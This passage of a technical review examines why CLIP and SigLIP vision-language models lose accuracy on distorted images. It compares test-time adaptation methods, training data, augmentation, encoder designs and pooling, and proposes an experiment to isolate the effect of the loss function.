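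Zero-shot classification most resembles that last arrangement, because the class texts have not been JPEG-compressed. A slight processing trace should therefore favour no class unless some class texts lie in its direction. This agrees with the two-class model, in which a shared shift is harmless unless the texts differ along it. The comparison is only an analogy, because Ramos and colleagues compared images with images, and their mild changes don't damage pictures as severe noise does.

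### Can spreading the embeddings restore accuracy?

Correlations can't settle whether crowding causes errors, but an intervention can provide better evidence. If crowding is a cause, separating the embeddings again should recover some of the lost accuracy. Several test-time adaptation methods, including Mint, UnInfo and BATCLIP, attempt this by adjusting a model while it processes unlabelled test images.

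#### Mint: pulling the classes apart

Mint, the method that Bao and colleagues developed, tries to increase inter-class variance. The true classes are unknown during testing, so it uses the model's own predictions as provisional labels. For each batch of images:

1. The unmodified model classifies the images.
2. Mint updates a running average of all embeddings so far and one for each predicted class.
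3. It works out how to change the encoder so that each embedding moves away from the overall average and toward the average of its predicted class. It then averages this change with those from earlier batches to reduce random variation.
4. It makes one such change to the encoder's LayerNorm parameters. These are learned numbers that rescale and shift the values passing between the encoder's layers.
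5. The adapted encoder produces the final answers, and Mint restores the original encoder while keeping the averages.

Bao and colleagues prove that, in their four-part model, one such step reduces the weight of the shared shift. It also increases the weight of the class signal if the provisional labels depend more on that signal than on irrelevant features or noise. Mint therefore needs a classifier that is already right reasonably often.

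These are its average accuracies, with all distorted images at severity 5:

| | CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, one prompt | 59.0% | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Distorted, seven prompts | 61.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| Distorted, Mint | 71.0% | 44.1% | 47.0% |
| Distortion types mixed, Mint | 65.9% | 39.8% | 45.2% |
| Clean, no adaptation | 88.3% | 68.4% | 73.0% |
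| Clean, Mint | 91.6% | 74.1% | 75.6% |

Compared with a single prompt, Mint recovers 41% of the accuracy lost to distortion on CIFAR-10, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 22% on ImageNet. Bao and colleagues confirmed that the inter-class variance of the true classes rose along with accuracy for four distortions in CIFAR-100-C. This is the most direct support for the idea that variance collapse contributes to the errors.

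Only part of Mint's gain comes from undoing the collapse. Mint uses seven prompts per class, and these alone account for 1.3 to 2.4 points. It also gradually moves each class's text embedding toward the average image embedding for that class, which could correct errors without changing the variance. On CIFAR-100, Mint improves accuracy by 5.7 points on clean images and 8.3 points on distorted ones, so much of its benefit on that dataset may come from fitting the model to the test set in general.

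Mint helps less when a test set mixes all 15 distortions. On CIFAR-10, the gain drops from 12.0 points to 6.9. This would make sense if Mint works by removing a shift that the images share, because images with different distortions have less of a shift in common. Small batches cause little trouble. Mint's running averages let it reach 70.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 45.8% on ImageNet-C even with one image at a time.

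#### UnInfo: spreading out all the images

UnInfo is Adachi and colleagues' method of tuning small matrices in the image encoder, which produced the gains reported earlier. It adjusts these matrices to reduce three quantities:

- the entropy of the predictions, so that the model becomes more confident
- the uniformity loss, so that the embeddings spread out
- the disagreement with a teacher, which is a slowly changing average of the model's recent versions

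UnInfo adjusts the balance between spreading out the embeddings and making predictions confident as it runs. It mainly spreads out the embeddings while predictions are uncertain or nearly all the same, then gives more weight to confidence once predictions are confident and varied.

Adachi and colleagues tested the components separately on ImageNet-C with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16:

| What the method optimises | Average accuracy |
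|---|---|
| Nothing (no adaptation) | 23.1% |
| Confidence only | 0.2% |
| Confidence and agreement with the teacher | 25.5% |
| The same, plus uniformity | 26.1% |
| The same, with changing balance (full UnInfo) | 27.1% |
| Confident and varied predictions only | 0.9% |
| Confident and varied predictions, plus the teacher | 26.8% |

Confidence and the teacher produce 2.4 points of the four-point gain. Adding uniformity, which spreads the embeddings, contributes a surprisingly small 0.5 points, not much more than the variation between runs. The changing balance adds another point.

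The method that rewards confident and varied predictions without a teacher can meet its objective by moving each image embedding close to the embedding of some class text, whether or not that text is correct. The predictions are then confident and spread over many classes, but accuracy falls below 1%.

Gaussian noise shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Adachi and colleagues plotted the embeddings before and after adaptation for four distortions, and the spread increased most under Gaussian noise. Accuracy rose only from 6.1% to 7.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs. Under defocus blur, where the embeddings were less crowded before adaptation, it rose from 28.3% to 31.5%. The plots are rough evidence because they compress hundreds of dimensions into two, but the results show that more spread doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

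#### All three methods, including SigLIP

BATCLIP adjusts the normalisation parameters of both encoders to make predictions more confident and classes more separate while keeping images close to their matching texts. Adachi and colleagues compared BATCLIP with Mint and UnInfo on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and included SigLIP in the comparison.

| Model | No adaptation | Mint | BATCLIP | UnInfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
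| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 23.1% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 27.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.1% | 25.6% | 18.0% | 26.3% |
| SigLIP | 25.5% | 30.2% | 25.6% | 29.4% |

Mint was designed to counter variance collapse in CLIP, but it also helps SigLIP, which is trained with the sigmoid loss. It gains 6.0 points for OpenCLIP and 4.7 for SigLIP. This makes a similar collapse in SigLIP more likely, although the improvement could have other causes, as it does in CLIP. OpenCLIP lost about 44 points to distortion, and Mint, the best method, restores only 14% of that.

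BATCLIP is less dependable on this benchmark than on CIFAR-10-C, where it helped all three models. Here it helps OpenCLIP, barely changes SigLIP's average accuracy and lowers the accuracy of OpenAI's model by four points.

The averages also hide large differences between distortions. These are Mint's results for five of them:

| Distortion | OpenCLIP, no adaptation | OpenCLIP, Mint | SigLIP, no adaptation | SigLIP, Mint |
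|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass | 11.9% | 28.5% | 12.3% | 24.1% |
| Elastic stretching | 13.2% | 28.4% | 16.1% | 28.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.1% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 15.6% |
| Contrast | 17.9% | 24.2% | 16.5% | 13.0% |
| Defocus blur | 28.3% | 24.9% | 26.5% | 21.4% |

Mint roughly doubles both models' accuracy under frosted-glass blur but lowers it under defocus blur. Under Gaussian noise, the models start at almost the same accuracy, but Mint raises SigLIP's by nine points and OpenCLIP's by only two. SigLIP's embeddings of noisy images must therefore have been easier for Mint to repair. The reason could be the training data or the loss, since the models differ in both.

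## Causes other than the loss: training data, augmentation and the image encoder

Released CLIP and SigLIP models differ in much more than the loss, even when their image encoders are the same size. The table compares three models with ViT-B/16 encoders.

| | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | softmax | softmax | sigmoid |
| Training data | WebImageText (private) | LAION-2B (public) | English part of WebLI (private) |
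| Image-text pairs | 400 million | 2.3 billion | up to 10 billion |
| Examples seen in training | 12.8 billion | 34 billion | about 40 billion |
| Input size | 224 × 224 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels |
| Pooling | class token | class token | attention pooling |
| Text length | 77 tokens | 77 tokens | 64 tokens |

Pooling turns the patch vectors into one vector for the image. CLIP uses the class token's vector. SigLIP has no class token and instead uses an extra attention block that computes a weighted average of the patch vectors.

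All three models use the same input size and patch size, so these can't explain any difference between the models. The limit on text length probably doesn't matter either. *Attentive Mask CLIP* (2022), which copies CLIP's text encoder, cuts or pads every text to 77 tokens, and a prompt like "a photo of a dog" fits easily within either limit. The remaining alternatives to the loss are the data, the amount of training and the pooling.

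### Why CLIP copes with natural shifts

The best-known argument that data matters comes from *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to natural distribution shifts: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

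"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" separated the effect of the captions from that of the images by using pictures that had both captions and class labels. It traced 463,622 ImageNet training pictures back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags, which contained the class name for 94% of the pictures. It then trained the same type of ResNet-50 encoder on these pictures in two ways, once with the captions and CLIP's loss and once with the class labels.

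The model trained on captions was less accurate, scoring 31.5% on ImageNet against 48.7% for the one trained on labels. But on most of the shifted test sets, both models did about as well as their ImageNet accuracy would predict, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from training. They started with an encoder trained only on the images from YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class, and trained the encoder to predict that class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so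 the two models had similar effective robustness.

None of the over a hundred prompt combinations tested explained CLIP's robustness. Models trained with several contrastive losses on ImageNet pictures alone had little or no effective robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the kind of images in the training set.

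This is good evidence that captions and contrastive training aren't enough to make a model robust to natural shifts. The evidence that training data makes a model robust is weaker, because Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness against ImageNet accuracy alone, which Shi and colleagues later showed can favour models trained on other data. None of the experiments used the sigmoid loss.

The conclusion also may not extend to distortion, because Fang and colleagues studied natural shifts and excluded synthetic changes such as Gaussian noise and blur. They ruled out the encoder's design and size in advance, citing Radford and colleagues' finding that neither affected CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. The results below show that the encoder matters a great deal on ImageNet-C.

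### Distorted pictures in web data

Training data can teach a model to cope with blur or noise only if some of the images are blurred or noisy. Li and colleagues easily found such images in LAION-400M but did not report how common they are. Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP does poorly on synthetic shifts because its training data lack such images. They could both be right if distorted images are rare, or if some types of distortion are much rarer than others.

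To test whether CLIP had benefited from seeing similar pictures in training, Wang and colleagues removed test pictures that closely resembled ones in YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that shares images with CLIP's training data. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, which has altered textures. This suggests that familiar pictures had helped CLIP on ImageNetV2 but not on Stylized ImageNet. Wang and colleagues could check only part of the training data because OpenAI has not released all of it.

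Li and colleagues built a new benchmark, LAION-C, from distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short vertical strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
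- Stickers pastes small pieces of other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each has five levels of intensity. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and made 11,400 choices in total. These are some of the average accuracies:

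| Model or person | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, a very large vision transformer | 67.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.3% |
| Best person | 55.2% |
| ViT-B/16 trained only on labelled images | 47.1% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained only on labelled images | 19.9% |

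Some large models handle unfamiliar distortions better than the best person tested. But web training isn't necessary for a good score, since the ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images beats the OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 by almost 11 points. The two models also differ in patch size and input size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. The results table doesn't include a SigLIP model.

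### How ImageNet-C can look both easy and hard

Li and colleagues consider ImageNet-C too easy for modern models, which average around 60% or more on it, but the zero-shot OpenCLIP model that Adachi and colleagues tested did far worse. Differences in test conditions explain most of this discrepancy.

| Model | Trained on ImageNet labels | Severity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | no | 5 only | 23.1% |
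| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | no | 1 to 5 | 40.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | no | 1 to 5 | 43.9% |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier | yes | 1 to 5 | 60.1% |

All four results are for 1,000 classes, and the last two come from Wang and colleagues. The first two rows differ only in severity. The ordinary classifier, which learned from ImageNet's labels, scores 16 points above OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP. The web-trained models in Li and colleagues' comparison were fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they also had this advantage.

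The number of classes affects accuracy too. Li and colleagues also used a version of ImageNet-C with only 16 classes, where random guessing is right 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the usual 1,000 classes. Mistaking a noisy husky for another breed is an error in the 1,000-class test, but still counts as correct with 16 classes because both are dogs. Many of the models they tested are also much larger than a ViT-B/16.

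Near-saturated scores on ImageNet-C are therefore compatible with very poor zero-shot accuracy under severe noise, and are not evidence that exposure to web images has solved the problem for zero-shot classifiers.

### What filtering the data does

Comparing CLIP models with the same encoder and loss but different training data gives more direct evidence of the data's effect. Tu and colleagues tested 12 such models on the six 3D distortions at severity 5. General accuracy is each model's average accuracy over ImageNet and six natural distribution shifts.

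| Training data | Filtered or curated | ViT-B/16, general | ViT-B/16, 3D | ViT-L/14, general | ViT-L/14, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | no | 61% | 32% | 68% | 38% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | yes | 67% | 35% | 76% | 45% |
| LAION-2B | no | 64% | 34% | 72% | 42% |
| DFN-2B | yes | 70% | 40% | 78% | 50% |
| CommonPool | no | 43% | 19% | 72% | 43% |
| CommonPool, filtered with a CLIP model | yes | 53% | 26% | 75% | 46% |

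The CommonPool rows use a larger pool for ViT-L/14 than for ViT-B/16. The "No" entries follow Tu and colleagues' labels, although LAION's creators also used CLIP to select its pairs.

Better training data helps. DFN-2B, whose image-text pairs were selected by a network trained on high-quality data, gave the best results with both encoders. The filtered set gave the better result in each of these comparisons, even though filtering might have removed blurry pictures that a model needs to learn from.

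Most of the gain reflects better recognition in general. Across the six ViT-B/16 models, the correlation between general and 3D accuracy is 0.99. A linear fit to them predicts 39% for the DFN-2B model, one point below its actual score.

OpenAI's CLIP scores higher on the 3D distortions than this pattern predicts. From its general accuracy of 59%, the line predicts 30% or 31%, but it scores 34%. A line fitted to the six ViT-L/14 models predicts 42% for OpenAI's, which scores 46%. SigLIP is within about a point of the line at both sizes. These calculations use rounded scores and few models, but OpenAI's CLIP has the same loss as the models used to fit the lines, so the loss can't explain its advantage. The most likely explanation is its training data, though the length of training may also differ.

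### Augmentation

Data augmentation could expose a model to distortions that are rare in its training images. OpenAI trained CLIP with random square crops as the only augmentation. According to *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024), one reason to avoid heavier augmentation is that some captions mention colours. If augmentation turns a red car blue, the caption "a red car" becomes wrong. Mild blur or noise should cause fewer conflicts, since captions seldom mention how sharp a picture is.

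Later recipes added more augmentation, with modest benefits. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), stronger augmentation raised zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet by about 0.8 points. However, *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training* (2023) conjectures that some augmentations constrain a model too much when its captions are already unreliable. Too little variation may also do harm. Tu and colleagues noticed that four CLIP models whose training crops always kept at least 90% of the picture were unusually poor at matching images with captions.

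The most detailed comparison is by Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*. They started with a standard CLIP recipe for a ViT-L/14 and changed it step by step, using the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs and roughly the same total computation. They measured robustness as the average accuracy on ImageNet and five natural shifts. These are the gains, in percentage points, from six of the steps:

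| Change | ImageNet | Six-set average |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size and examples seen doubled | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Different optimiser and higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Final training stage at 336 pixels | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Extra information about patch positions | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Attention pooling | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| More augmentation | not reported | +0.7 |

Together, these steps raised the six-set average by 5.7 points while keeping the softmax loss. The augmentation was heavy random cropping, changes in brightness and saturation, and horizontal flips. It helped most on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Bolya and colleagues say that varying brightness and saturation helps in low light. They did not add blur or noise, and none of their six test sets contains artificial distortion.

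Evidence from ordinary classifiers suggests that augmentation also affects robustness to distortion. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that both convolutional networks and transformers were more vulnerable to ImageNet-C's distortions when trained without augmentation.

No one seems to have published a test of whether adding blur or noise to images during caption matching affects CLIP's or SigLIP's accuracy on distorted photographs. SLIP and SigLIP 2 come closest, but they compare altered images only in a separate, image-only loss. The test would need distortions that differ from those used in training. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some augmentations improved ImageNet-C scores only because they resembled its distortions.

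### Convolutional networks and transformers

OpenAI trained several image encoders on the same 400 million pairs with the same loss, so comparing them isolates the encoder's effect fairly well. Wang and colleagues tested six of them on ImageNet-C and averaged the results over all five severity levels. RN50x4 and RN50x16 are enlarged versions of ResNet-50.

| Image encoder | Clean ImageNet | Three noise types | All 15 distortions | Retained accuracy |
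|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 45% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 22.4% | 32.1% | 51% |
| RN50x4 | 66.3% | 26.0% | 34.4% | 52% |
| RN50x16 | 70.7% | 36.8% | 41.4% | 59% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 35.4% | 40.3% | 64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.4% | 37.5% | 43.9% | 64% |

The transformers lose much less accuracy under distortion than the ResNets do. ViT-B/32 is three points less accurate than RN50x4 on clean images but six points more accurate on distorted ones. Chandhok and Tandon found that a ResNet-based CLIP lost considerably more accuracy than a transformer-based one under snow, fog, motion blur and noise.

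Transformers may need a large training set to be more robust than ResNets. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compared ordinary classifiers trained on labelled collections of different sizes. With a small training set, the transformers were less robust than ResNets of similar size. After training on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, they were more robust to most ImageNet-C distortions. CLIP's training set of 400 million image-text pairs is closer in size to JFT-300M than to the small set.

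Tu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for 3D distortions, reporting that convolutional CLIP models withstand them better than transformer models do. They compared only models trained on LAION. They plotted accuracy on distorted images against accuracy on clean ones, with a separate line for each type of encoder. The convolutional line was steeper, and the difference in slope grew as the distortions became more severe.

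A steeper slope means that distorted accuracy rises faster as clean accuracy improves. Whether a convolutional model beats a transformer with the same clean accuracy also depends on the height of each line. The paper's one direct comparison at base size used two models trained on LAION-2B, both with a general accuracy of 64%. The convolutional ConvNeXt-Base scored 35% on the 3D distortions, and ViT-B/16 scored 34%. The advantage is negligible at this size but may be larger among the most accurate models.

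The two sets of results also come from different convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues tested ResNets, while the other results use ConvNeXt, a newer design from 2022. Knowing only that a CLIP model's image encoder is convolutional is therefore not enough to predict how well the model will perform on distorted images.

The encoder type can't explain differences between SigLIP and CLIP when both use vision transformers, but it can distort comparisons between whole model families. The nine OpenAI models that Pathak and colleagues tested at low resolution included ResNets, which would lower the average for OpenAI's CLIP regardless of its loss.

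### Patch size and pooling

A larger patch could in principle help with noise, because random noise partly cancels where the encoder averages over the pixels in a patch. A patch 32 pixels wide has four times as many pixels as one 16 pixels wide, so the noise in its average is half as large, but the average also captures coarser detail.

In Wang and colleagues' results, larger patches gave at most a tiny benefit under noise. Across the three noise types, ViT-B/32, which has the larger patches, retained 56% of its clean accuracy, and ViT-B/16 retained 55%. ViT-B/16 was more accurate on all 15 distortions, and its largest lead was nine points, under snow. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* also found that smaller patches improved performance when the training set was large. However, smaller patches require more computation, so the gain may not come from the finer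 detail alone.

Pooling could affect robustness in a similar way. Let vᵢ be the vector for patch i and wᵢ its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The pooled vector is Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ. If distortion adds an independent random error with variance σ² to each patch vector, the variance of the pooled error is

σ² · Σᵢ wᵢ²

With equal weights on 196 patches, the variance of the averaged error is σ²/196. If attention spreads all its weight evenly over just ten patches, the variance is σ²/10, so the typical error is about 4.4 times as large. But attention can also give almost no weight to patches that the distortion has ruined. Neither equal weighting nor attention removes an error that is the same in every patch, as a uniform change in brightness might produce.

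This calculation is only a rough guide, because by the last layer attention has mixed information across the patches many times and their errors are no longer independent. CLIP's class token also collects information through attention, so it may behave much like SigLIP's pooling.

The available experiments show that pooling affects accuracy on undistorted images, but they don't test whether it affects accuracy under blur or noise. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, replacing the class token with an average of the patches raised clean ImageNet accuracy by about 1.5 points. Bolya and colleagues gained 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.9 on their average across six test sets by using SigLIP-style attention pooling, but they kept the class token as one of its inputs.

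### Models meant to differ only in the loss

Two studies suggest that the choice of loss can affect robustness to distortion. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), classifiers trained to give images with the same label similar embeddings had a lower mCE on ImageNet-C than classifiers trained with cross-entropy. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that contrastive losses generally improved robustness in models trained on clean ImageNet images. But these changes in loss are larger than the change from CLIP to SigLIP, because they alter which images a model learns to treat as similar.

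Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, trained a SigLIP model that is much closer to CLIP than the released SigLIP models are. They were testing whether the patches showing an object match its name better than the background patches do. Their method required a class token, so they took OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, including its text encoder and tokeniser, and trained it with the sigmoid loss on LAION-400M for 32 epochs, with a total batch size of about 131,000. The model reached 57.45% on ImageNet.

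Schaffer and colleagues compare this model with ViT-B/32 CLIP models that have the same architecture but were trained by other groups. They state that only the loss differs, but the training data differs too. This model was trained on LAION-400M, while the three CLIP models in their main table were trained on OpenAI's data, LAION-2B and MetaCLIP's data. They also chose their own optimiser settings to prevent sudden jumps in the loss. Any difference between the models on distorted images could therefore come from the data or the training settings. Schaffer and colleagues report no test on such images.

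A smaller ViT-B/32 trained with the sigmoid loss has similar limitations. Hugging Face's *Model card for ViT-B-32.cc12m-siglip* reports that the model was trained on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned images, and scores 42.72% on ImageNet. The card warns that its comparisons with another family of models combine differences in optimiser, batch size and loss. For one of those models, a larger batch accounted for most of the gap.

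Zhai and colleagues trained matched models on WebLI, and Nezhurina and colleagues did the same on DataComp-1.4B. These models are better controlled, but both groups compared the losses only on undistorted images. No one seems to have published a matched comparison of the two losses on ImageNet-C.

### An experiment that would isolate the loss

Such an experiment would need the following steps:

1. Train one model with the softmax loss and one with the sigmoid loss on the same image-text pairs, with the same encoders, pooling, text length, input size and augmentation.
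2. Use the same batch size and number of examples for both. Zhai and colleagues found almost equal clean accuracy at a batch size of about 32,000, which would make the distorted scores easier to compare.
3. Spend the same effort tuning the optimiser for each loss, because settings that suit one may handicap the other.
4. Repeat each run several times with different random starting weights.
5. Test every model on clean ImageNet and on all 15 ImageNet-C distortions at all five severities, with the same prompts and correct text padding.

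Repeated training runs matter because the effect may be small. If accuracy on distorted images varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then with five runs per loss, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.5 × √(2/5), or 0.32 points. The difference would have to be about 0.7 points to be significant at the 5% level.

A small version of this experiment would need little compute, since each of the eight CC12M runs in Hugging Face's comparison used only two GPUs. Its results might not hold for models trained on billions of pairs, however. Testing the matched models that Nezhurina and colleagues have already trained would require no new training.

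An extended version could test the idea that the sigmoid loss pushes harder than the softmax loss to bring blurry training photographs closer to their captions. Researchers would train both kinds of model twice, once on the original images and once with a fifth of them blurred but their captions unchanged. Let G be the gain in accuracy on blurred test images that comes from adding the blurred training images. The quantity of interest is

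G(sigmoid) − G(softmax)

A clearly positive value would support the idea. If both gains were large but equal, the benefit would come from the blurred training images, whichever loss the model used.
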